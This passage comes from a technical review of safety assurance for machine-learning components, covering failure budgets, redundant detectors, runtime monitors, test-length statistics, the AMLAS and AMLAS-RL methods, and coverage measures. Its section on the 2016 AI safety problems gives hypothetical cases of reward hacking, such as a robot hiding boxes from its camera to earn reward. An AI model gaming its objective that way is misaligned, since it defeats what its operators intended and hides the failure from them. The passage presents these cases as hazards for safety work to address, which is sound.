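Safety engineers also have to convert a failure budget per hour or per flight into an error rate per image. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through the conversion for an aircraft emergency braking system. A camera on a taxiing aircraft supplies images to a neural network, which looks for "No Entry" signs so that the system can warn the pilots. (The full system can also brake automatically, but Pai considers only the warning.)

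Aviation engineers normally set no failure rate for software, and neither does IEC 61508. Pai instead gives the learned component its own failure budget. A trained network always returns the same answer for the same image, so its mistakes are systematic, but some images occur more often than others. If each possible image is weighted by how often it occurs, the share of wrong answers is a probability of failure.

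The pilots still look for signs themselves, so a failed warning counts as a minor failure, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. A fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into a hazard, allots 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to signs that the learned component misses. An aircraft is expected to meet two signs per flight, so the budget is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.

The network has several chances to find each sign. It must do so from no more than 85 metres away, while the aircraft moves at up to 15.4 metres a second. The pilot's three-second reaction uses up 46 metres and braking at 6 m/s² another 20, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. The design allows 12 images in its detection window, and the system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six of them. It misses the sign if the network fails in seven or more. If p is the chance of a miss in any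 one image, and the misses are independent, the chance of missing the sign is

P(miss) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. Setting P(miss) to 2 × 10⁻⁴ gives p ≈ 0.124. Pai allows a margin and requires p to be at most 0.1, at which the formula gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the budget. An abstract limit on failures per taxi operation has become an instruction that ML developers can use directly: find the sign in at least 90 percent of the test images that contain one.

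He also estimates how much data developers need to be confident in that figure. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of independent samples η needed to keep the chance of an estimation error larger than ε below δ:

η ≥ (1 / 2ε²) ln(2/δ)

Pai takes half the difference between 0.124 and 0.1 as the permitted error, so ε = 0.012, and sets δ to 10⁻³. These values require 26,393 samples. Halving the permitted error would quadruple that number.

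The weakest assumption is that the network's errors on different images are independent. Twelve images taken within a second or so show nearly the same scene, and a network that fails on the first because of a reflection will probably fail on the rest. In the extreme case, the network either finds a sign in all 12 images or misses it in all 12. A network that misses the sign in 10 percent of images would then miss 10 percent of signs, 500 times the allowed rate, while still meeting the 90 percent requirement.

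Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but says the formula is for setting requirements, not verifying them, and that engineers must verify the component with realistic sequences of correlated images. This defence works only if they test whole sequences against the original requirement of 2 × 10⁻⁴. The per-image figure is useful as a design goal but is weak evidence of safety. Pai also leaves out false alarms and signs that resemble "No Entry", and concedes that this makes his requirements too optimistic.

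### When two detectors share their mistakes

A car on a busy road has no attentive pilot as its first line of defence, and its targets are much stricter. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector misses the person in 2 percent of encounters where a miss would cause a collision, and that the car has one such encounter every 100 hours. The car then has 0.02 × 0.01 = 2 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous misses an hour, which is 2,000 times McDermid and Jia's example target of one unsafe failure in 10 million hours (10⁻⁷ an hour).

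Engineers might add a second detector that also misses 2 percent, and let the car brake if either one reports a person. The table shows the effect of adding a second and a third detector.

| Arrangement | Chance that all detectors miss | Dangerous misses per hour | Multiple of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 0.02 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2,000 |
| Two, fully independent | 0.02² = 0.0004 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 40 |
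| Two, sharing 10% of their misses | 0.002 + 0.018² ≈ 0.0023 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | about 230 |
| Three, fully independent | 0.02³ = 0.000008 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.8 |
| Three, all sharing 10% of their misses | 0.002 + 0.018³ ≈ 0.0020 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | about 200 |

The rows with sharing assume that a tenth of each detector's misses, or 0.2 percent of encounters, happen in scenes where every detector fails at once, which safety engineers call common-cause failure. They also assume that the remaining misses, 1.8 percent of encounters, are independent. A third detector would bring the car within its target if all misses were independent, but with shared misses it lowers the failure rate only from about 230 times the target to about 200 times. With any number of detectors, the car can meet the target only if fewer than one in 2,000 of each detector's misses is shared.

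*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) proposes this kind of redundancy for systems under functional safety standards. The vehicle standard ISO 26262 requires no further measures against three or more independent faults occurring together. Morikawa and Matsubara believe the same rule could cover simultaneous wrong outputs from three or more learned components. They ask for components with different inputs, or with different models, training data and development teams. Such diversity should reduce the shared misses, but it doesn't establish how many remain, and the table shows that the result depends almost entirely on that number. Bloomfield and Rushby's warning that no feasible test can prove independence applies here.

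### Choosing between redundancy, monitors and a narrower domain

Redundancy works best against failures with different causes. For example, fog that stops a camera from detecting a person may not stop a radar. Besides misses shared by both detectors, the main drawback is false alarms. If the car brakes whenever either detector reports a person, it brakes for the false alarms of both. Requiring both to agree would reduce false alarms, but the car would then fail to brake for a person whom either detector missed. Burton and colleagues add that parallel sensing and cross-checks lower the demands on each learned component but require many more parts and more money.

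A runtime monitor can reduce the rigour required in developing the component it checks. Fenn and colleagues explain that aircraft designers may develop a simple monitor to level A, the most demanding level of rigour, and the complex function it checks only to level C. They see compelling evidence that runtime assurance, in which the monitor can switch to a backup, works well in aviation.

Fenn and colleagues are less sure that it carries over to machine learning. Under current aviation practice, a learned function behind a level A monitor would still have to reach level C, and the monitor would have to detect all of the function's failure conditions in all operating conditions. They doubt that either is feasible. The third condition is that no failure of the learned function can disable the monitor, which they consider easier to meet by keeping the two separate.

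It is hard to decide what the monitor should check. It can check the inputs and reject images unlike the training data, but many programs that recognise unfamiliar inputs are themselves learned, and they can miss an object that differs from familiar ones in a way the training never covered. A monitor that checks the outputs needs a definition of a safe output, which is hard to write without knowing what is in front of the car. Engineers can also give the monitor its own sensors to look for conditions such as poor light, but critics cited by Fenn and colleagues expect these sensors to be worse than the main system's.

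When a monitor detects trouble, the system still needs a safe way to respond. Stopping a car on a motorway is itself hazardous, and a backup that takes over frequently must be good enough to do much of the driving. The switch between the main system and the backup may also happen at a bad moment. The National Academies committee recommends milder responses where there is time. For example, if the car cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, it can slow down and approach until it detects the object more clearly.

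Narrowing the operating domain reduces the number of dangerous encounters rather than catching errors after they happen. Burton and colleagues cite motorway systems that may not overtake and city vehicles confined to a well-mapped area. If such restrictions cut the illustrative car's dangerous encounters from one in 100 hours to one in 10,000, the failure rate with two detectors that share a tenth of their misses would fall from 230 times the target to 2.3 times. This gain does not depend on the detectors being independent, but the restrictions make the car less useful to customers.

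The restriction fails if the car does not notice that it has left the domain. The car can enforce limits on place and time with a satellite receiver and a clock, but it may need another learned component to recognise fog or rain, and that component will also make errors. New things also appear inside the domain. The committee describes roads as an "open world", in which a car will meet vehicles and objects that did not exist when its developers collected their data.

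For the pedestrian detector, it makes sense to first restrict the domain to limits that conventional equipment can enforce, because this reduces the demands on the other safeguards. A second channel based on a different physical principle can then catch many of the remaining misses. Monitors are most useful for dangers that engineers can define exactly, such as an obstacle within braking distance, and least useful for judging whether the detector has interpreted a scene correctly.

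### How long a failure-free test would have to last

Engineers still have to show that the finished car meets its target. The simplest way would be to drive it and count the dangerous failures. If these occur independently at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than λ, the testers need a drive so long that a car with exactly that rate would get through it without failure only 5 percent of the time:

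e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3 / λ

For λ = 10⁻⁷, T is about 3 × 10⁷ hours. One car would have to drive continuously for about 3,400 years, or 1,000 cars for about 3.4 years. A single dangerous failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 × 10⁷ hours. The software and the conditions would also have to stay the same throughout for all the hours to count.

Testers can save time by staging dangerous encounters instead of waiting for them. If one occurs every 100 hours, a target of 10⁻⁷ an hour allows one miss in 100,000 encounters. By the same formula, testers then need about 300,000 encounters without a miss. For Pai's aircraft, which has a much looser failure target, they need about 15,000 taxi operations. The encounters must be independent and must resemble those in real use. That is hard to guarantee, because the test set may lack the same scenes as the training data. The National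 Academies committee reaches a similar conclusion about unfamiliar objects, because nobody can check before deployment whether the unfamiliar objects in a test represent those the system will meet in use.

Other evidence has to make up the difference. With Bayesian statistics, an assessor can combine test results with earlier evidence, such as experience with a similar system. Optimistic starting assumptions can dominate the conclusion, however. Conservative Bayesian inference limits this risk. The assessor states only what the earlier evidence supports, for example 90 percent confidence that the software meets its engineering target, and then calculates the result under the least favourable assumptions consistent with that statement.

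Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, extend the method to driving records that lack detail. They consider a safety monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, and a record that lists only "failures" does not show which occurred. Salako and Muhammad find that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

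Better records are hard to produce. If the monitor intervenes and the car brakes safely, nobody sees what would have happened without braking, so engineers have to simulate it, and the simulation may be wrong. Successive decisions on one drive also resemble each other, so the usual assumption that they are independent is at best approximate.

Salako and Muhammad also describe earlier research on staged deployment. An operator begins with limited driving, and each safe period supports a conservative prediction for the next, longer one. Staged deployment keeps the risk small while evidence is scarce, but it cannot immediately justify a claimed failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. It also exposes some members of the public to a system whose failure rate is still uncertain.

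Architecture can also provide evidence. Suppose the car has a conventional emergency brake in addition to its detector, and the limit is again one miss in 100,000 encounters. If the two fail independently, the system meets the limit when the brake misses no more than one encounter in 1,000 and the detector no more than one in 100. About 3,000 failure-free test encounters for the brake and 300 for the detector would support those figures, whereas testing the combination directly would take about 300,000. This reduction in testing depends entirely on the assumption of independence, which the engineers would have to justify by analysing what the two have in common, such as the power supply and scenes that are difficult for both.

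## The ML layer: data, training and verification

Once safety engineers have set a numerical requirement, ML developers have to build a component that meets it and show that it does. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) divides this work into four stages and lists the properties that the product of each stage should have. These properties are the ML lifecycle desiderata in McDermid and Jia's model.

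For example, a robot arm might stack boxes in a warehouse. A camera above it sends images to a learned detector, and the arm stops when the detector reports a person within three metres. The DSR might require the detector to find such a person in at least 95 percent of images, whether the person is standing, crouching or lying on the floor, and in any lighting the warehouse uses (the figures are invented).

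### Four stages and fourteen desiderata

In data management, developers collect and label images and set some aside for verification. In model learning, they choose a type of model and train it. In model verification, testers check the trained model on images not used in training. In model deployment, engineers install the model in the machine, monitor it and update it. Poor results at one stage often send the work back to an earlier one.

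McDermid and Jia describe this lifecycle as having three stages and leave out deployment, possibly because Ashmore and colleagues group the first three stages under the name "machine learning workflow". The omission leaves a gap, because a detector that passes every test may then run on a different processor or be used around a different mix of people.

| Stage | Desideratum | Evidence for the warehouse detector |
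|---|---|---|
| Data management | Relevant | The images come from the same type of camera, at the same height, in similar warehouses |
| | Complete | A count of images for each combination of posture, clothing, distance and lighting, with the gaps listed |
| | Balanced | Enough images of crouching and lying people, as well as standing ones |
| | Accurate | A second person relabels a random sample, and the team records how often the labels differ |
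| Model learning | Performant | The share of people found and the number of needless stops |
| | Robust | The same figures with glare, a failed lamp or dust on the lens |
| | Reusable | A record of where any pre-trained parts came from and what faults they have |
| | Interpretable | Pictures showing which parts of an image influenced a sample of decisions |
| Model verification | Comprehensive | At least one test for every requirement and operating condition |
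| | Contextually relevant | Tests that vary dust and lamp brightness, not just abstract pixel noise |
| | Comprehensible | A report that describes the missed people in words, such as "crouching, in dark clothes, beside a pallet" |
| Model deployment | Fit for purpose | Repeated tests on the arm's own camera and processor |
| | Tolerated | A demonstration that the arm still stops in time after a wrong output |
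| | Adaptable | A procedure for updating the model while the arm is locked |

Developers can check balance by counting images. Completeness is harder to check because nobody has listed every scene that could occur in the warehouse. Ashmore and colleagues separate the conditions the system should meet in normal use from those caused by a failure or an attack. For example, a fly on the lens is part of normal use, while a cracked lens is a failure. Developers can find the failure conditions by working through the system's design, but measuring how well the data cover normal use remains an open problem.

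Accurate labelling also depends on deciding what each label covers. Ashmore and colleagues ask whether a person walking astride a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist. In the warehouse, labellers might disagree about whether to label a driver sitting in a forklift truck as a person. The hazard analysis should settle the question, since the arm could injure the driver too.

Researchers have proposed alternatives to code coverage for neural networks, but Ashmore and colleagues found no basis for saying how much coverage is enough. Their survey lists 35 open challenges across the four stages. Developers can therefore use the desiderata to decide what evidence to collect, but not to decide when they have enough of it.

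### AMLAS, stage by stage

The University of York developed a method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) from this lifecycle. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages. The first two connect the learned component to the system's hazards, and the other four follow the lifecycle. At the end of each stage, engineers fill in an argument pattern, a template of claims with blanks for the project's details.

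| Stage | Inputs | Activities | Outputs | Claim in the safety argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | Decide which requirements apply to the component | Requirements allocated to the component | The component meets these requirements in the stated environment |
| 2. ML requirements | Allocated requirements; system and environment descriptions | Translate them into measurable terms; validate them by expert review or simulation | ML safety requirements; validation results | The ML requirements preserve the intent of the originals, and the model meets them |
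| 3. Data | ML safety requirements | Specify, generate and validate the data | Development, internal test and verification data; a justification and a log | The data are sufficient to develop and verify the model |
| 4. Learning | ML safety requirements; development and internal test data | Train candidate models, test them and choose one | Model; development log; internal test results | The development choices were appropriate, and the model passes its internal tests |
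| 5. Verification | Model; ML safety requirements; verification data | Test independently and, where feasible, prove properties mathematically | Verification results; justification of the data | The model meets each requirement on inputs it did not meet in development |
| 6. Deployment | Model; system and environment descriptions; platform specification | Record assumptions, check the platform and test the integrated component | Assumptions log; platform report; integration results | The requirements still hold in the finished system, and engineers can manage broken assumptions |

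Stage 3 produces three separate datasets. Developers train on the first and use the second to choose between models. The verification team keeps the third, which the developers never see. The verification data do not have to be balanced, and Paterson and colleagues recommend filling them with realistic but difficult cases. For the warehouse, these might include people half hidden behind pallets at the end of a night shift.

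The York group illustrates AMLAS with a car's stop-sign detector. Hazard analysis yields three requirements. The detector must find and correctly locate a sign within 80 metres in 95 percent of images, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1 percent, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. At stage 2 the group combines these into one requirement, a mean average precision of at least 0.90.

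This translation can hide a failure to meet one of the original requirements. Precision is the share of reported signs that are real, and recall is the share of real signs that the detector reports. Average precision is the area under a graph of precision against recall. A detector that finds 92 percent of signs, places them perfectly and never raises a false alarm would score 0.92. It would pass the combined requirement but fail the original requirement to find 95 percent of signs. Paterson and colleagues ask developers to show that the chosen threshold satisfies all three original requirements, but developers could not show this for the example detector. Separate limits on misses, false alarms and position errors would be safer.

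The group also requires the detector to reach the same score under varying rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. On their scale, rain, fog and glare each have four levels and the other conditions each have three, which makes 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations. One data requirement is that there be samples of every viable combination. In the example, the data contain too few images of heavy rain, so the developers add synthetic ones and then have to justify how well these represent real rain.

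At deployment, the car's processor needs a lighter software library that stores the model's parameters with less numerical precision. The engineers therefore repeat the verification on the car's hardware. AMLAS also calls for monitoring in service to check that the component keeps meeting its safety requirements. If it doesn't, the wider system has to respond, for instance by switching to another component.

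Teams have applied AMLAS to pedestrian emergency braking, wildfire alerts and medical decision support. These applications show that people can carry out the method, but Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating how well it produces a clear safety case. They also leave open how to justify the data desiderata on safety grounds, so an engineer can follow every stage and still have no rule for how many images of crouching people are enough to make the arm safe.

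### AMLAS-RL and the delivery vehicle

AMLAS was designed mainly for supervised learning from a fixed set of labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, the system generates its own data as it acts. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos et al., 2025) adapts the method as AMLAS-RL. At stage 3, plans for training, internal testing and verification replace the three data sets. The data desiderata apply to whatever generates the experience, usually a simulator. It must reproduce the real dynamics (accuracy), supply inputs like those in service (relevance) and cover the operating environment (completeness). The training plan must also make the system explore widely and revisit situations where necessary (balance).

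The deployment stage changes the most. At this stage, engineers log sequences of states instead of single wrong outputs, because a dangerous situation may develop over many steps.

The case study uses a simulated vehicle that carries goods past eight unsafe zones and one obstacle. In at least 60 percent of missions, it must reach its destination before its energy runs out. It must also spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones and hit the obstacle in no more than 10 percent of missions. The developers tested it from random starting positions. A verification team repeated those tests, then ran more with the vehicle starting within 0.2 to 0.3 metres of the obstacle. The team also used model checking, in which a program calculates probabilities from a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle's behaviour.

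| Measure | Requirement | Developers' tests (1,000 runs) | Random verification (500 runs) | Starts near obstacle (250 runs) | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach the destination | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | No more than 20 in a mission | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Missions that hit the obstacle | No more than 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

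Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle fails the first two requirements when it starts near the obstacle, and they send the project back to stage 3. The result supports using independent verification, since the developers' own tests had not indicated a problem.

With 250 runs, a measured success rate of 57.6 percent is compatible with a true rate of about 52 to 64 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The developers' 60.2 percent is compatible with about 57 to 63 percent. Both ranges include 60 percent, so the tests establish neither that the vehicle meets the 60 percent requirement in general nor that it falls short of it near the obstacle.

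The time in unsafe zones is a bigger problem, because the 20-step limit applies to each mission but the table gives averages. If a quarter of missions had 50 steps in the zones and the rest had 4, the average would be 15.5, even though one mission in four broke the limit. The team should have counted the missions that exceeded it.

The published formulas also contain slips. The properties for reaching the destination and for collisions have their code numbers swapped. The reward formula subtracts a negative penalty, so as printed it would reward the vehicle for crashing. The results suggest that the software used the intended versions. But a model checker can only check the property it is given, so stage 2 reviews need to cover the formulas as well as the prose.

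### The five problems of 2016

McDermid and Jia left open whether the problems of AI safety research map onto the lifecycle desiderata. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sorts its five problems by cause. Side effects and reward hacking arise when the designer specifies the wrong objective. Scalable oversight is a problem when the designer can evaluate the right objective but doing so often is impractical. Unsafe exploration and distributional shift can cause harm even when the objective is right, because the system has learned too little or from unsuitable data.

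The warehouse detector only reports what it detects, so most of these problems barely affect it. Suppose instead that the warehouse buys a mobile robot that learns to move boxes through reinforcement learning.

| Problem | Example | Nearest desideratum | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional shift | The robot moves from a bright hall to a dark cold store | Robust, with monitoring at deployment | Close |
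| Side effects | It knocks over a ladder because that shortens its route | None | Safety requirements cover foreseen cases |
| Reward hacking | Rewarded for a clear floor, it hides boxes from the camera | Comprehensive | Partial |
| Scalable oversight | A supervisor can inspect only one stack in a hundred | Accurate or interpretable, depending on the definition | Weak |
| Safe exploration | While learning, it tries a faster turn beside a worker | None | None |

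Robustness closely matches distributional shift, as McDermid and Jia noticed. But Amodei and colleagues want a system both to recognise that its surroundings have changed and to behave well in the new ones. In the lifecycle, the desideratum "robust" covers behaviour, while monitoring at deployment covers recognition. McDermid and Jia left out deployment, so their best match omits recognition.

McDermid and Jia treat side effects as hazards. This works for objects that analysts have foreseen, such as a ladder, because they can write a DSR about them. The research problem concerns the side effects they did not anticipate. *Concrete Problems* uses vases as its example, and *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) repeats the point that a complex environment has too many kinds of "vase" for designers to penalise damage to each one.

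A general penalty for changing the environment is hard to define. If the robot loses reward whenever the warehouse differs from its initial state, it has an incentive to stop workers from moving boxes. Designers could instead compare the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing is not a safe baseline for a robot holding a heavy box in the air. Until researchers have a workable measure of side effects, developers cannot test whether a system meets a desideratum for them.

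Ashmore and colleagues partly cover reward hacking by including loss functions that fail to capture the original intent among the errors that comprehensive verification should find. Testers can find such errors only if they measure something other than the reward. AMLAS-RL includes this precaution and gives the example of a vehicle that earns a high reward by always driving in reverse, which may endanger its load. None of the desiderata for model learning requires the objective to agree with the DSRs. Adding one that does would let reviewers catch some of these errors before training.

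*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) provides early experimental support for treating the objective separately. In small simulated worlds, two learning algorithms became good at collecting the visible reward but failed the tests for problems such as side effects and reward gaming. Neither algorithm had a built-in way to handle these problems, so better training on the same reward would not have fixed them.

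"Scalable oversight" means different things in the two papers. Amodei and colleagues use it for the problem of training a system well when human judgements are scarce, which is closest to the accuracy of labels. For McDermid and Jia, it is people's ability to monitor a system and confirm its decisions, which is closer to interpretability and to the human monitors that Ashmore and colleagues allow for at deployment. Neither definition includes a desideratum about how much supervision a system needs.

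The desiderata cover data, models, test results and installed components. They leave out safe exploration because it concerns how training is conducted. A robot training in a simulator cannot hurt anyone, so the question is whether the simulator is accurate. If the robot keeps learning beside real workers, safety engineers need a separate hazard analysis of the training, with DSRs that limit what the robot may try.

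With the current desiderata, developers cannot deal with all five problems inside the ML layer. Side effects and safe exploration need work at the system layer, and reward hacking needs a new desideratum.

*Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) sorts ML techniques under three engineering strategies: inherently safe design, better performance and robustness, and detection of errors during operation. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) starts from five weaknesses of neural networks in driving (poor generalisation, efficiency, explainability, plausibility and robustness) and links each to a hazard and a safety goal. Of these, only generalisation and robustness overlap clearly with the 2016 list. The paper's severity and exposure ratings are judgements rather than measurements. Both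 papers help engineers choose safeguards for a detector, but they help less with a robot that learns by acting.

### When good results mislead

A detector can score well because its test images resemble its training images. The warehouse camera might take 25 images a second. If developers shuffle the images from a recording before splitting them into training and test sets, almost every test image will be nearly identical to a training image. Ten thousand images from 20 recordings may contain little more independent evidence than 20 scenes. The clearest sign of this problem is a sharp drop in the score when developers hold out whole days, people or warehouses instead of single images. They should divide the data that way before training and give the verification set to a separate team.

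Data leakage is a related error in which the training data contain information that will not be available in service. In an example from Ashmore and colleagues, patient identifiers have distinctive values for people already diagnosed with a disease, so a model can learn to recognise the identifiers instead of the disease. An unexpectedly strong correlation between an irrelevant feature and the right answer is a warning sign. The remedy is to remove any feature that could not legitimately support the answer.

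A test set can still be too narrow even when it is kept separate from the training data. Mohseni and colleagues cite research that found the fixed test set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, insufficient for reliably judging how well modern image classifiers generalise. The verification team needs images from new places as well as unused images from the places already sampled.

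Averages can also hide dangerously poor performance on a subgroup. If the warehouse detector finds 940 of 950 standing people and 20 of 50 crouching people, its overall score is 96 percent, above the required 95, but it misses 60 percent of crouching people. AMLAS-RL reports a milder measured example, in which a delivery vehicle averaged 15.51 steps in unsafe zones from random starts and 23.48 from starts near the obstacle.

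A wide gap between subgroups is one sign, and a report with no subgroup figures is another. Developers should take the subgroups from the hazard analysis, set a minimum performance level for each, and test enough examples. To show with 95 percent confidence that the detector misses no more than 5 percent of crouching people, they need about 60 independent cases without a miss, and more if it misses any. The original 50 would have been too few even with no misses.

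Claims of robustness often go further than the tests behind them. In formal verification, engineers try to prove a statement such as

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, h(x′) = h(x)

Here x is a test image, x′ is an altered version, h is the model and ε limits the size of the alteration. The proof covers every alteration of the type in the formula within that limit, which no finite set of tests can do, but only for the images that have been checked. Paterson and colleagues add that these methods do not yet scale to many of the neural networks used in industry.

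A graph illustrates a proof about fog by showing the stop-sign detector falling below its requirement once the fog level passes 0.5. The graph does not show measured data. Even with real data, an engineer would have to convert 0.5 into metres of visibility and show that the mathematical model of fog resembles real fog. The result would not extend to fog combined with glare.

One sign of this mistake is a claim that a model "is robust" with no mention of a perturbation, a range or a set of images. Engineers can correct it by stating all three in physical terms. They should also test beyond the expected range to find where the detector fails, and make sure the machine stops before conditions reach that point.

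Confidence scores cause similar trouble. Mohseni and colleagues report that the probabilities produced by deep neural networks do not fully represent their uncertainty, so a monitor that relies on them cannot guarantee to predict failures. Developers can check the scores by grouping detections with similar confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with the share that is correct. A common summary is the expected calibration error:

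ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of detections in group b and N is the total. Suppose 800 of the warehouse detector's reports have an average confidence of 0.95, and 94 percent of them are correct. Another 200 have an average confidence of 0.75, but only half are correct. The error is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.058. That looks small, although the scores in the second group are badly wrong, so developers should report each group separately as well as the total.

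Developers can often correct the scores by adjusting them on a separate set of images, and they should repeat the check for dark clothing, crouching people and poor light. Adjustment will not catch every confident mistake, such as the misclassified pedestrians in Yang and Wang's simulator. If the warehouse detector fails to detect someone lying behind a pallet, there is no score to correct, so the arm needs another way to find that person, such as a pressure mat or a light barrier.

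## The software layer: the code that trains and runs the model

Every test result at the ML layer is the output of a program. The warehouse developers train and score their detector with scripts, the scripts call libraries that other people wrote, and the robot arm runs a separate program. Defects in these three kinds of code reach the arm by different routes, so the defences against them differ.

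### How a defect reaches the arm

The scripts for data handling and training stay on the developers' computers. They load the images, attach the labels, train the network and calculate its scores, usually in Python. If a script sorts the image files by date and the label files by name, it runs without an error message, but the network learns from the wrong labels. The mistake affects the network's parameters, and inspecting the arm's own software will not reveal it. A mistake in the scoring script does not change the detector but can hide its failures. Developers can run the scripts on a few images with known results, ask a second person to write the scoring program independently, and record which version of the scripts produced each model.

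Third-party libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch do most of the arithmetic. Few teams could review all that code, and a new release may change a calculation slightly, so that training on the same images produces a different network. The checks supplied with such software also have limits. In the security case for its software, ONNX (2026), the project behind the Open Neural Network Exchange file format for passing trained networks between tools, claims that reading an untrusted file is memory-safe but warns that a file could still exhaust the computer's resources. It offers its model checker only on a "best-effort basis", so a file that passes may still be faulty. Developers can keep to one version of a library, monitor its list of known defects, repeat a standard set of tests after any update, and leave the library out of the finished product where possible.

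The inference program runs on the arm's own processor. It scales the camera image, applies the network and passes the answer to the controller, so a defect in it can directly affect how the arm moves. The scaling step might be x′ = (x − low) / (high − low). If someone enters the same value for both limits, the program divides by zero, and later steps can turn the result into the value "not a number". Checking whether that value is greater than 0.8 always returns false, so the arm keeps moving even when someone is there. The inference program is short and changes rarely, which makes it the best candidate for the full discipline of safety-critical software engineering.

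*Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova, Jahangirova et al., 2020) classifies faults that occur in practice, based on 1,059 code changes, issue reports and forum posts about TensorFlow, Keras and PyTorch, and interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners. The taxonomy has five main categories, shown here with simple examples.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | A layer is missing or has the wrong size |
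| Tensors and inputs | An array of numbers has the wrong shape or type |
| Training | The loss function is unsuitable, or a script prepares the data wrongly |
| GPU usage | The program sends data to the wrong graphics processor |
| API | The program calls a library function incorrectly |

Training was the largest category. Humbatova and colleagues then surveyed 21 other developers about 15 narrower categories. For each of 13 categories, at least half of the developers had encountered such a fault. The taxonomy classifies faults but does not measure how often each kind causes harm. But most of its categories concern scripts and library calls, where coding rules for the finished product would not help.

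### Established practices

The C language lets a programmer write `if (distance = 3)`, which sets the distance to 3 instead of comparing it with 3, and always treats the condition as true. MISRA C, a rulebook that began in the car industry, excludes error-prone constructions like this one, and tools can enforce many of its rules. SPARK, a subset of the Ada language, goes further by letting a programmer state conditions, such as that "low" must be less than "high". The SPARK tools then try to prove that no part of the program breaks these conditions or divides by zero. McDermid and Jia count such tools, which combine a language subset with static analysis, among the most powerful available.

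A static analyser without such proofs could still flag the scaling formula as a possible division by zero. McDermid and Jia used a lighter tool, Pylint, on the Python code of their dosing system. General-purpose analysers are unlikely to flag the script that sorted images and labels differently, because each line is valid code.

Traceability means linking each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. The rule that the arm stops when a person comes within three metres can be linked to a line of code that compares a distance with 3.0, and to tests at 2.9 and 3.1 metres. The requirement to detect crouching people can be linked to training images and test results, but not to any particular parameter of the model.

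Engineers also need to check their tools, because a compiler can insert an error and a test program can miss one. Tool qualification means showing that a tool is reliable enough for engineers to skip some checks on its output. In *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) used a code generator qualified under the aviation document DO-330 to translate a neural network into C. This let them skip low-level tests of the generated code and the usual analysis of its data flow and control flow. The qualification covers only the translation into C, not the scripts that trained the network.

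### Why code coverage says little about a network

Structural coverage measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. Suppose the arm's controller contains this line:

`if (person_detected && distance < 3.0) stop();`

A single test that makes the arm stop executes every statement. Branch coverage also needs a test in which the arm carries on. The strictest common measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. This takes three tests here: a person at two metres, no person but a distance reading of two metres, and a person at four metres. If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", the last two tests would expose the mistake.

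A layer of a neural network needs only a few lines:

```
for each neuron j:
    sum = bias[j]
    for each input i:
        sum = sum + weight[j][i] * input[i]
    if sum > 0: output[j] = sum
    else:       output[j] = 0
```

A single image will normally achieve 100 percent statement and branch coverage, because some neurons have a positive sum and others do not. MC/DC requires no further tests, since the only decision has one condition. The same code can run a network with a thousand weights or a billion. If all the weights were replaced with random numbers, coverage would almost certainly still be 100 percent, although the detector could no longer tell a person from a pallet.

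Researchers therefore looked for a measure inside the network. One such measure, neuron coverage, is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. If 900 of 1,000 neurons do so, coverage is 90 percent. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) listed neuron coverage and a version of MC/DC adapted to networks as possible ways to serve the original measures' purpose.

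Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues later generated tests that deliberately raised neuron coverage (*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, 2020). Those tests found fewer defects, looked less natural and were more biased towards particular outputs. This is understandable, because an active neuron shows only that the network responded to an image, and a strange image can activate many neurons without resembling anything in a warehouse. For their 2026 network, Valot and colleagues reported no neuron coverage tests and relied instead on measured accuracy, calculated limits on intermediate values and a comparison with the trained original.

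### What carries over from ISO 26262

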